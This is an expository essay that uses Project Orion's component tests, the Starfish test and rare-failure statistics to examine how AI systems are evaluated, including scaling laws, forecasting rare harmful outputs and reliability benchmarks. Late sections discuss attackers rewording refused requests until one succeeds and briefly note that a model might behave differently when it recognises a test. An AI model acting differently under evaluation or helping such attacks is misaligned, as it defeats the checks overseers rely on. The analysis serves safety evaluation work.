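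The Orion models are a good test of this disagreement. Like the ship, they had a plate, shock absorbers, an ejector and a series of explosions, so counting shared features would make the two look very similar. But the models could not show how the ship's plate would stand up to heat. Engineers use water to model oil flowing in pipes, even though the two liquids look and feel quite different. For physical models, at least, Sterrett has the stronger case, though her approach is harder to apply where nobody knows which ratios matter.

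### The limit that General Atomic set

In 1965, Nance and colleagues published calculated designs for engines of three sizes. The table gives their figures, plus a last column derived from them. Specific impulse measures efficiency as the number of seconds for which a pound of propellant can provide a pound of thrust.

| Diameter | Thrust (lb) | Specific impulse (s) | Engine weight (lb) | Thrust ÷ weight |
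|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 530,000 | 2,720 | 180,000 | 2.9 |
| 10 m | 780,000 | 3,300 | 240,000 | 3.3 |
| 12 m | 970,000 | 3,670 | 380,000 | 2.6 |

General Atomic worked out the 10-metre engine in the most detail and based the other two on it. Nance and colleagues warned that scaling the figures to engines smaller than 8 metres or larger than 12 was "not valid" without carefully reconsidering the constraints behind the 10-metre design.

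Their own figures show why they were right to be careful. Between 8 and 10 metres, the weight rises by 60,000 pounds. A straight line through those two designs predicts that a 12-metre engine would weigh 300,000 pounds, about a fifth less than General Atomic calculated. The two designs also suggest that thrust will keep growing faster than weight, but the ratio of thrust to weight falls at 12 metres. A trend can mislead after a single step, even when every point on it comes from the same team using the same methods. The 1959 model was about a metre across, an eighth of the diameter of the smallest engine in the table.

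### A dimensionless number for AI

An equivalent for AI would be a number that evaluators could calculate from known facts about a system and its tasks. Two systems with the same value would have to behave alike in some stated respect, such as how often they give dangerous advice, even if one were a thousand times larger. Nobody has established such a number. Sterrett considers it an open question whether the idea of similar systems applies outside physics, and mentions ecology, economics and anthropology as possible fields.

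A small and a large model can have the same ratio of words in their training text to parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and still differ enormously in ability. This ratio is therefore not an AI equivalent of the Reynolds number for flow, though candidates like it are easy to invent.

The pi theorem probably won't provide a better candidate. It simplifies a problem by removing arbitrary units such as the metre, but parameters, words and computing operations are counts, which have no such units. It also requires a complete list of the quantities that matter, and no one has such a list for a model's honesty or its skill at persuasion. An evaluator who left out a quantity could make the same mistake as the engineer who forgot viscosity.

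Developers who train models of several sizes and fit a scaling law to the results have something closer to Heller's scale series. But Heller's group could attribute the low waves in the shallowest water to friction and surface tension, and state the limits of their method as minimum values of two dimensionless numbers. AI developers have no comparable way to say where a fitted trend should stop holding. If behaviour changes qualitatively just above the size of their largest model, the results from smaller models may look steady, as the cylinder's drag did before it dropped.

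## Testing heat, force and structure separately

No chemical experiment could reproduce every effect of a nuclear explosion on an Orion ship, so General Atomic divided the problem. Day and Nance sorted the effects into nuclear radiation, heating at the surface of the pusher plate, and the mechanical response of the plate and shock absorbers. They argued that engineers could study these almost independently, and called this property separability. Without needing a ship, one group could then measure what hot gas does to a small piece of metal while another struck cold plates with chemical explosives.

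### Why the effects might be separable

Suppose that the damage *D* to a plate depends on heating *H* and force *F* in this way:

*D* = *aH* + *bF* + *cHF*

The terms *aH* and *bF* are the damage that heat and force each do on their own. The term *cHF* is the extra damage they do together, for instance because hot steel is weaker than cold steel. The problem is separable if *c* is close to zero. Experimenters can measure *a* and *b* by heating one plate without striking it and striking another without heating it. These tests can't measure *c*, because either *H* or *F* is zero in each one, so the evidence for separability has to come from elsewhere.

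General Atomic based its case mainly on timing. The debris would press on the plate for about 100 microseconds, while the plate and shock absorbers would take about a second to finish moving. In a time *t*, heat travels roughly √(*κt*) into a metal, where *κ*, the thermal diffusivity, is about 0.000012 square metres per second for ordinary steel. In 100 microseconds, heat would therefore travel about 0.035 millimetres, less than the width of a typical human hair. The plate would barely move either. Even at 10,000 g, the acceleration the shock absorbers had to smooth out, it would travel only half a millimetre. By the time the debris had gone, the heat would hardly have entered the steel and the shock absorbers would hardly have begun to compress, so they would respond to the speed the plate had gained, regardless of what had pushed it.

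The engineers also planned to coat the plate with oil. Day and Nance wrote that calculations and tests showed a layer a few thousandths of an inch thick would keep the steel below 250°F (about 120°C) through a thousand explosions. Fresh oil after each explosion, or after every few, would also give each explosion the same surface to act on. Heat and force could thus be tested separately partly because of the design, and only as long as the oil supply worked. If the machinery left a bare patch, heat and force would act on the same steel.

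General Atomic relied on calculation for nuclear radiation, using established methods for designing shields. The engineers found that the dose from thousands of explosions would be well below the level at which structural materials measurably weaken. They saw no way for the radiation from one explosion to change the effects of the next, except by adding to the total dose. This was probably the most reliable part of the argument, since the methods had a track record outside Orion and the estimated doses left a wide margin.

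### Hot gas on small targets

Heating mattered mainly because it caused ablation, the loss of material from the plate's surface. Dyson recalled that the ship could survive if each explosion boiled off less than a few milligrams per square centimetre. At 3 milligrams, 800 explosions would remove 2.4 grams per square centimetre, or about 3 millimetres of steel. At ten times that rate, the plate would lose 3 centimetres. The engineers therefore needed to know the rate fairly accurately. Losing more material would also make the ship less efficient.

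To measure ablation, the team used chemical explosives to drive plasma (gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons) at small targets in a vacuum. The pressure on the target and the duration of contact were similar to those expected on the ship. The temperature reached about 84,000 kelvin, compared with 120,000 at the ship's plate. Day and Nance pointed out that the plasma would transfer most of its energy by radiation in both cases, so the same methods of calculation applied.

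But the plasma was too slow and too dense. These two errors partly cancel in the pressure, which grows with density and the square of speed. A stream at half the right speed can still produce the right pressure if it has four times the right density. Other effects of speed and density may not cancel.

The temperature difference also matters more than it looks. A perfect radiator gives off energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so it would radiate about four times as strongly at 120,000 kelvin as at 84,000. The plasma was not a perfect radiator, but the ratio gives an idea of how far an experiment can fall short even when it reproduces the main mechanism.

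The team used these experiments to check SPUTTER, a computer program that calculated what the plasma would do at the plate. By early 1961, SPUTTER had confirmed earlier calculations that ablation would be tolerable. By early 1962, experiments had roughly confirmed the program, and by 1964 the team could compare its calculations with measurements microsecond by microsecond.

SPUTTER was one-dimensional, so its plasma could move only towards the plate or away from it. Real plasma can also flow sideways or churn. Day and Nance said one purpose of the experiments was to study such effects, because calculations might not be able to handle them. Small targets were not ideal for this, because plasma spreading sideways reaches their edges much sooner than it would reach the edge of a plate 10 metres across.

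### Blows on plates and shock absorbers

To test the structure, the team needed a chemical explosion that would push on a plate the way a nuclear one would. Bulk explosive was good enough for early estimates of how much energy the shock absorbers could store. But Nance and colleagues wrote that bulk explosive could not reproduce how the pressure would change over time and vary from the centre of the plate to the edge. So the team developed a way to shape the push, and in 1964 used it to strike steel plates and shock absorbers repeatedly.

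The shaped blows could match or exceed the expected peak pressure of 100,000 pounds per square inch, nearly 7,000 times atmospheric pressure, but they ended too soon. According to the Air Force Weapons Laboratory's *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion Project (Project Orion)* (1965), a test report that General Atomic prepared, they delivered about two-thirds of the impulse expected for the 10-metre engine. Impulse is force multiplied by time. A plate that receives two-thirds of the impulse gains two-thirds of the speed and less than half of the kinetic energy. The engineers could still produce full stress in the thinner sections of the plate, but not in the thick centre, where the ship would receive its hardest push.

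Day and Nance sounded more confident a few months later. They described the basic technology for these blows as "now well developed" and expected the detailed fitting to take a moderate effort. But a realistic test of a whole engine would have needed a blow whose strength varied smoothly by a factor of ten across the plate, and General Atomic still listed that as future work in the test report.

Some steel specimens withstood up to 41 strong blows with no detectable change, while others of the same type developed flaws under similar loads. One welded specimen cracked in the metal around the weld but hardly at all in the weld itself. The engineers suspected flaws in the original rolled plate, and admitted that some of the failures were difficult to explain. They wanted to repeat the blows up to several thousand times before drawing any conclusion about which materials to use.

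The engineers had considerable trouble attaching the first stage of the shock absorber to the plate. This stage was to consist of gas-filled rings shaped like doughnuts. One reinforced ring survived 22 blows at full speed, and its response closely followed the calculations. Full-size sections of the plate with attachment points had also withstood many strong blows. The engineers reported that they had successfully tested every element of the attachment except "the final operation of assembling the torus to the plate" (the torus is the ring). They could continue testing only by bolting the ring down with clamps, which they hoped to eliminate from the finished design.

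Everything worked except the step that joined the two components, which shows that the success of individual parts is weak evidence that an assembly will work. This joint is not evidence against testing heat and force separately, because both of its parts belonged to the mechanical side of the problem.

The engineers also compared the tests with a program called BAMM, which calculated how a plate bends when a blow is not spread across it in proportion to its weight. The tests and calculations agreed well, though the engineers called this agreement preliminary. They had no program for off-centre blows, even though an Orion would receive such blows throughout its flight and David's stability study depended on their effects.

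### The argument from the tests to the ship

General Atomic's reasoning from these experiments to the ship had three premises:

1. Calculations agree with experiments where the experiments reach conditions that the ship would meet.
2. The same physics governs the conditions that no experiment has reached.
3. The separate effects barely interact, so engineers can add the results together.

Dyson relied heavily on the agreement between calculation and experiment. He wrote that the explosive-driven jets covered only part of the range of temperatures, pressures and durations that mattered for the ship, but that within that part they checked the theory in detail and gave the team confidence that it "had not overlooked anything essential". That inference is reasonable if any important missing effect would have shown up in the part of the range they tested, but an effect that barely matters at low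 speeds would not have shown up there.

The dates are also a reason to treat Dyson's recollection with caution. Dyson left in September 1959, but Day and Nance date even the rough confirmation of SPUTTER to early 1962. Dyson may have been thinking of earlier experiments and calculations. If so, the detailed check he remembered was probably less demanding than the comparisons the team could make in 1964. Some of the later agreement may also have come from the team adjusting its methods.

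Extending the theory beyond the overlap was harder to justify. Suppose the program leaves out an effect that adds 1 per cent to ablation at the speed of the test plasma and grows with the fourth power of speed. Nobody would notice it among ordinary experimental errors, but at three times the speed it would add 81 per cent. General Atomic could reply that it knew the main mechanism, radiation, which dominated in both the experiment and the ship. That would make a large surprise less likely, but it would not rule out an effect that nobody has thought of.

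In October 1964 Nance wrote that the plasma experiments had confirmed the predictions "under achievable experimental conditions", but he did not yet consider the ablation problem resolved. He added that the team had designed definitive experiments that could produce the missing information within a very few years. By May 1965 Day and Nance believed that the theory was accurate enough to predict ablation from a nuclear explosion, although they too wanted small underground nuclear tests to settle the details. The two statements are compatible if the theory was good enough for designing a ship but not for committing to one. Nance's caution was better founded than Dyson's confidence, because the experiments had not reached the required speed.

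Day and Nance thought it unlikely that major "cross-coupling", meaning interaction between the parts of the problem, would produce unpredictable results. The difference between 100 microseconds and one second is a strong argument for this in a single explosion, but it is less useful for a series of explosions, because one second is also the time between them. Day and Nance also described the engine's response to repeated blows as a very involved problem, since its many components depended on one another.

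One of these connections was part of the design. Shock absorbers turn some of the energy of each blow into heat, and Orion's engineers planned to use vapour from the coolant to eject the next pulse unit. The ejection would help determine where that unit exploded, and so how hard and how squarely its blast struck the plate. That blow would then affect how much heat the shock absorbers produced for the next ejection. Testing the shock absorbers or the ejector alone would break this loop. The engineers could try to calculate the loop's effects, but they could not use the separate tests to check their calculations.

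### A surprise in the Pacific

Tests with chemical explosives could not check General Atomic's other main program, MOTET, which calculated how the material of a pulse unit would spread out after the explosion. That check came from Starfish, a nuclear weapons test in the summer of 1962. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976) describes it as a 1.4-megaton explosion 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific.

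According to Hoerlin, nobody expected Starfish to create such an intense and long-lived belt of radiation around the Earth, or to damage three satellites. Nance and colleagues wrote that debris from the explosion also expanded in an unusual and unanticipated way. After the explosion, General Atomic used MOTET to calculate what should have happened, and the result was close to the observations. Nance and colleagues considered this "strong verification of the code's validity".

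They also called it a close prediction, but a calculation made after the event is weaker evidence than one made before. Analysts must choose such a program's starting conditions and simplifications, and which observations to compare it with. If they already know the answer, they may keep adjusting these choices until the result looks right, even without meaning to. They are also more likely to publish a success than a failure.

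A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a sound program has a 90 per cent chance of matching the observations. An unsound one has a 5 per cent chance of matching a surprising result in advance, but a 50 per cent chance once its users know the answer and can adjust the program. Someone who initially thinks the program is equally likely to be sound or unsound should be about 95 per cent confident that it is sound after a successful advance prediction, but only 64 per cent confident after a match obtained with hindsight.

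There is no evidence that General Atomic adjusted MOTET in this way. The program had been producing descriptions of pulse units since 1960, so it was not designed to fit Starfish. If the team took all its inputs from information about the bomb and left the program unchanged, the match was nearly as good evidence as a correct prediction. Nance and colleagues do not explain how the team chose the inputs, and neither do Day and Nance.

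The match was probably also narrower than it sounds. Hoerlin writes that the Earth's magnetic field largely governed the motion of the debris, some of which followed the field lines down to about 100 kilometres altitude. The published descriptions of MOTET cover fluid motion and radiation transport but not magnetic forces, so it is unlikely to have reproduced the whole event. The comparison presumably concerned the first stage of the expansion. That stage was the most relevant to Orion, because its debris would travel only a short distance, but the ship's pulse units would have been far smaller than the Starfish bomb.

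Dan Winske, a retired Los Alamos physicist quoted by the American Physical Society, recalls that a physicist of the time "could probably only do a one-dimensional calculation" of such an explosion. MOTET worked in two dimensions, so General Atomic had a better tool than his account suggests. If General Atomic had run MOTET before the test and recorded the prediction, Starfish would have been a much stronger check. Starfish is also slight evidence against confidence like Dyson's, because its planners knew nuclear explosions well and still overlooked important effects in conditions they had rarely tested.

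### The tests that General Atomic planned

Day and Nance set out a development plan in which General Atomic would have tested more and more of the engine together, rather than build a ship on the basis of separate tests alone. The table lists the plan's main steps, with the last column inferred from the set-ups they describe.

| Step | What the engineers would have tested | What would still have been missing |
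|---|---|---|
| Components | Materials, seals, oil supply and ejection, partly in vacuum chambers; then full-size plates and shock absorbers under single chemical blows | The rest of the engine |
| Whole engine on the ground | A 10-metre engine, upside down on a stand, under 100 or more chemical blows at one per second | Nuclear heating, vacuum and free movement |
| Underground | Nuclear debris striking samples of plate, and the pulse units themselves | A working engine under repeated explosions |
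| Ballistic flight | An uncrewed engine firing pulse units more than 120 kilometres up, then coming down in the sea for inspection | Long operation and a crew |
| Orbit | Crewed engines, firing first a few pulse units and eventually thousands | A complete voyage to another planet |

The steps would have overlapped. The engineers planned some underground tests early in the programme, before they had built a full-size engine, and a later series to measure how much the yield of the pulse units varied. On the ground, they could have reloaded the stand after each burst of chemical explosions and continued until the engine wore out or was shown to be durable enough. The orbital tests alone would have required fourteen launches of the Saturn V, the rocket that later took astronauts to the Moon.

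Under this plan, no complete engine would have been exposed to a nuclear explosion until the ballistic flights. Day and Nance wanted to postpone nuclear tests in space as long as possible, and they believed that repeated nuclear tests on the ground would cost too much because the space between the explosion and the engine had to be a vacuum. The plan made economic sense, but throughout the engine's development the team would have had to assume that heat, force and structure could be tested separately. If heat and repeated blows combined to cause unexpected damage, the team would have discovered it only after finishing the design. The ballistic flights would have tested this assumption properly, and the engineers would have recovered the engine to inspect it.

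None of these later steps took place, and Day and Nance still listed even the first nuclear test of ablation as a future milestone. The 1963 treaty would have prohibited the flights planned as the final steps, though it allowed underground tests. In *External Pulsed Plasma Propulsion And its Potential for the Near Future*, a NASA paper from around 2000, Bonometti, Morton and Schmidt say that the project ended primarily for political reasons and that they see no formidable technical obstacles to a new version. Yet more than three decades after Nance asked for definitive experiments, they still warned that ablation from each explosion could be significant and could dramatically affect thrust and efficiency.

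### Models, tools and other agents

AI developers also test components separately. They may give a model questions to answer, check that a tool refuses unauthorised requests, and measure how well another program detects mistakes. But they often release an agent, a system that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser and sometimes other agents. The separate scores describe this system only if the interactions between its parts do not matter much.

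A 2026 review of AI risk management by Ziosi and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that the interactions missed by component tests are small. In discussing why methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, they write that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, prompting, connected tools and interactions with other systems downstream. A developer that considers the model alone when listing what people might do with it is therefore working from an incomplete description. Ziosi and colleagues don't measure the size of this problem, so a developer can't use their review to estimate how wrong a particular set of component tests will be.

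Suppose, for example, that one agent writes code and makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of its programs. A second agent reviews code, and in tests on programs written by people it catches 90 per cent of serious mistakes. If it does equally well on the first agent's work, serious mistakes will get through in 0.5 per cent of programs. But if both agents use the same model, the reviewer may miss the kinds of mistakes the first agent makes. If it missed 80 per cent of them, mistakes would get through in 4 per cent of programs, eight times as many. Both test scores could still be correct, because neither test measured how well the reviewer catches the first agent's mistakes.

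Orion's engineers had a physical reason to expect little interaction between heat and force within a single explosion, since the heat had so little time to enter the plate. AI developers have no comparable reason to expect little interaction between a model and its tools, because a tool's output becomes part of the model's next input and affects how the model uses the tool next. A small error can grow as these steps repeat. The process is more like Orion's chain of heat, ejection and impact than its separation of heat from force.

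Unlike General Atomic, however, developers can put the model, its tools and other agents together in a closed environment and run the whole system many times before release. Deciding which system to assemble is difficult because customers often choose the tools themselves. Ten optional tools make 45 pairs and more than 1,000 possible combinations, and a customer may connect an eleventh that the developer has never seen.

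## Estimating rare failures from few trials

Even testing a complete system can leave its failure rate very uncertain. A device that works in every one of a few trials may be almost perfectly reliable, or its testers may have been lucky. Statisticians can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be after such a run of successes.

### What a run of successes shows

Call the chance of failure in one trial *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. Statisticians often rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

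*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

In the November 1959 flight, six charges probably went off in a row. That result alone gives an upper limit of 39 per cent on the failure rate. The true rate was probably far lower, since people had plenty of other evidence that chemical explosives go off when fired.

For longer runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 medical article, recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has been harmed. The article credits the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published a paper in 1983 on whether an absence of failures means that all is well.

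Orion's engineers would have needed a much longer run than six. Day and Nance planned to fire about 100 production pulse units in underground tests of yield (the energy released). If all 100 had fired, the upper limit on the rate of duds would have been about 3 per cent. At that rate, a long flight of 1,000 pulses would have about 30 duds.

To have a 95 per cent chance of 1,000 pulses without a dud, the ship would need a dud rate of about 0.005 per cent, or one in 19,500. Showing that the rate was this low would take about 58,000 faultless trials, compared with the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests that all countries combined have carried out.

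| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Duds per 1,000 pulses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the 1959 flight) | 39% | 390 |
| 100 (planned yield tests) | 3% | 30 |
| 6,400 (all units planned for the orbital tests) | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

These figures assume that each trial has only two possible outcomes, that the trials are independent, and that the chance of failure is constant. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, lists these assumptions. The last two might not have held for Orion. If 100 pulse units came from five batches, and a manufacturing fault ruined either a whole batch or none of it, testing them all would amount to only five independent trials. The upper limit on the share of bad batches would then be 45 per cent. The chance of failure might also rise during a flight as the machinery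 wore out. Firing a unit at the bottom of a well also would not show whether a ship could eject, position and arm it correctly.

The estimate also depends on which trials it includes. Leaving out the models that broke up before the 1959 flight makes the machine look more reliable than it was, unless the team had fixed the causes of those failures.

### Surviving a dud

A ship would not need 58,000 faultless trials if it could survive an occasional dud. Missing one push in 1,000 would hardly affect its speed, and the crew could make up the loss with a spare unit. But a dud would endanger the pusher plate, which would swing back down with no explosion to meet it. In a 1998 interview for the website Web of Stories, Dyson recalled that the crew would then need a way of "rescuing the pusher plate before it disappears". The ship would also have an unexploded nuclear device nearby, and Day and Nance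 listed disarming and destroying misfired units among the possible development problems.

Designing a ship to survive duds could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a ship could survive any single dud but not two in a row. At a dud rate of 0.7 per cent, it would meet about seven duds in 1,000 pulses but have about a 95 per cent chance of never meeting two in a row. About 430 trials without a dud would be enough to show a rate that low.

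This calculation assumes that one dud does not make the next more likely, which is doubtful if the cause is a jammed ejector or a bad batch. It also assumes that the rescue always works. If it failed once in 100 attempts, seven duds would give the ship about a 7 per cent chance of disaster. But engineers could test a rescue mechanism far more cheaply than a nuclear device. For instance, the 1965 plan called for repeated chemical explosions on the ground, and engineers could have left out some of the charges and seen how the plate moved.

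### Learning from near misses

Testers can also learn more from each trial by measuring how close it came to failing. Suppose the yields of the pulse units followed a bell curve, and the ship could tolerate any yield within four standard deviations of the average. Only about one unit in 16,000 would fall outside that range. A hundred tests would be too few to measure such a low rate by counting failures, but engineers could use them to estimate the average and standard deviation fairly well, then calculate the failure rate from the curve.

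The weak point is the assumption about the curve. A dud usually has its own cause, such as a broken connection, rather than being an extreme case of ordinary variation in yield. That cause may not show up in the yields of the units that worked. Measuring near misses is therefore most useful for failures that develop gradually out of normal behaviour.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

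AI developers have to extrapolate much further. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically evaluate a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If a model gives 1,000 harmless answers in a row, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.3 per cent, which would still allow three million in every billion.

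Jones and colleagues try to narrow the gap by measuring how close a refused query came to producing the unwanted behaviour. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query on most attempts and comply on a few. The share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour is the query's elicitation probability. Two queries may both get a refusal in an ordinary test, even though one would produce the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion.

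The group's method uses the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, because most of the risk often comes from them. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *ψ* = −log(−log *Q*(*n*))

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in the evaluation. Under the formula, −log *Q* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. For example, if the worst query in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Applying the same factor twice more gives about one in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and one in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

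The assumption has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training. The theory does not guarantee that they chose the right pattern, or that 1,000 queries are enough for it to appear.

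To test the method, the group had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely a particular harmful answer was from each of four models made by Anthropic, where most of the group worked. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

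The forecasts were useful but rough. For the worst query in the larger set, they missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of those misses probably concerned probabilities too small to matter, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. An underestimate of the risk could lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the method underestimated it only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler one.

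The group also ran a smaller, more realistic test. They sampled at least 100 complete answers to each query and looked for a key term anywhere in the text. They considered only cases where none of the first 100 queries had succeeded more than half the time, and forecast whether any query in the larger set would. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time. This test is closer to what developers want to know, but it takes much more computation because each query needs so many answers.

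Individually unlikely failures can add up to a large risk. If a million queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 evaluation queries, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half that of the simpler method.

The paper tests the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, because checking a forecast required measuring the true answer. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. The paper predicts that this will require "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot, which is true of the distance along the axis but does not show that the line stays straight.

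A different kind of query could make the extrapolation wrong. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that is unlike anything else people try and nearly always works. A sample of 1,000 queries would have only a 1 per cent chance of containing one of these. Its ten highest values would normally give no hint of the trick, because this failure has a separate cause, like a dud among pulse units with normal yields. A billion queries would include about 10,000 examples.

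### Right once and right every time

A single attempt can also miss ordinary mistakes if they are rare. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try and could solve every family given four tries, but they averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently.

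In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the stricter score counts a family only if all 16 answers are right, four for each of its four versions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 per cent on a single try and 92.4 per cent on whole families. If its mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have got all 16 answers right for only about 70 per cent of families. Its mistakes must therefore have clustered in a few families.

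Asking the same question six times shows whether a model is reliable on that question, but because of this clustering, it is a poor substitute for asking six different ones. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the statistical analysis allowed for this by treating the family, rather than the single answer, as the unit when calculating margins of error.

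These scores do not estimate how often a model fails at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. A random sample of easy questions would probably give higher scores. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' single-attempt scores.

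Rojas concludes that a model with a small error rate can still fail most tasks with many steps. At 97 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of completing a task without an error falls below half after 23 steps. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. A system that checks its work may recover from a mistake, as a well-designed Orion might have survived a dud. The exam does not measure recovery, because each question needs only one answer and the models had no tools.

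### Why deployment is not a larger sample

All these calculations become less reliable when the tested cases differ from those in use. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a company that uses a model to inspect photographs should expect a different error rate from one that uses it to sort letters. A developer can partly reduce this difference by testing on queries from past users or a small trial release. But people find new uses for a model as they learn what it can do, so past queries gradually become less representative. The model may also behave differently in tests if it can distinguish them from ordinary use.

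Attackers create a harder problem because they respond to the model's answers. The queries in the misuse experiments by Jones and colleagues came from a fixed set of instructions, and the program that wrote them did not learn from earlier refusals. A real attacker can reword a failed request or send it again. The rule of three also helps the attacker, because a query that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300. If the attacker then publishes a query that works, thousands of people may copy it, and a request that was one in a million during testing becomes common.

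Developers can imitate attackers by searching for queries that cause failures. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice and may miss others by trying the wrong queries. The search also does not show how often real users will send the queries it finds. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. The data would then come from actual users, including some attackers, but a failure could already do harm by then.

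## Predicting large AI models from small ones

Developers often have to judge a model before they have trained it. The largest training runs take months and use much of a company's computing power, so the company must decide in advance what to build and what precautions it will need. It therefore trains much smaller models by the same methods and extrapolates from them with a scaling law, often one based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training).

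### Fitting a curve to small models

Scaling laws work best for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Language models learn mostly in a first stage called pretraining, in which they repeatedly guess the next token (a word or piece of a word). To calculate the loss, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then average the results over many tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The result is also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37 per cent would have a loss of 0.99. At 47 per cent, the loss would be 0.76.

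In the simplest scaling law, loss *L* depends on compute *C* as follows:

*L* = *E* + *AC*^(−*α*)

The constant *E* is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two constants describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. A made-up example shows how a developer could find all three:

1. Train models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute, and measure their loss on text that they have not seen. Suppose the results are 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25.
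2. Find the floor. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.50 and the second by 0.25. If each further increase achieves half as much as the last, the remaining falls add up to 0.25, so *E* is 2.00.
3. Subtract the floor, which leaves 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25. The first result gives *A* = 1, and halving with every factor of 100 gives *α* ≈ 0.15.
4. Extend the curve. At a million units, the formula gives 2.00 + 0.125, or 2.125.

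Small measurement errors grow when the curve is extended. If random variation had raised the third measurement from 2.25 to 2.27, the same steps would give 2.16 at a million units and a floor of 2.07. An error of 0.02 would have become 0.04 in the forecast, about a third of the distance left to the true floor. Real developers reduce this problem by fitting the curve to many more runs. *Scaling Laws*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes leading teams as ready to "bet a year of cluster time" on the extended curve.

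### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues made these curves widely known with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula above to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using partial results from it, the company predicted the model's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code. The prediction was very accurate, and it is better evidence for the method than General Atomic's match with the Starfish explosion, which the engineers calculated afterwards.

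OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would write a working program, which is closer to a useful skill. It based its forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast, for one of the easier groups, was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate. But GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

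Other abilities were harder to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether a bet was wise given its odds, after a good bet has lost or a bad one has won by luck. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better, which no one would have predicted by extending the trend. OpenAI also did not publish GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders could not repeat the fit or work out how far the company could safely have extended it.

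### Ten steps in a row

Loss can fall smoothly while success at a task seems to appear suddenly. For example, if an answer requires ten steps, a single mistake makes it wrong, and mistakes are independent, then the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
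| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A tester with 100 questions would probably see no correct answers from the first model and at most one from the second, and could conclude that neither had the ability. Going from 90 to 99 per cent per step would then look like a breakthrough. A tester who had recorded accuracy per step, or plotted the logarithm of the success rate, would have seen steady progress, because that logarithm is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per step. OpenAI's programming forecasts used an average of the logarithms of success rates.

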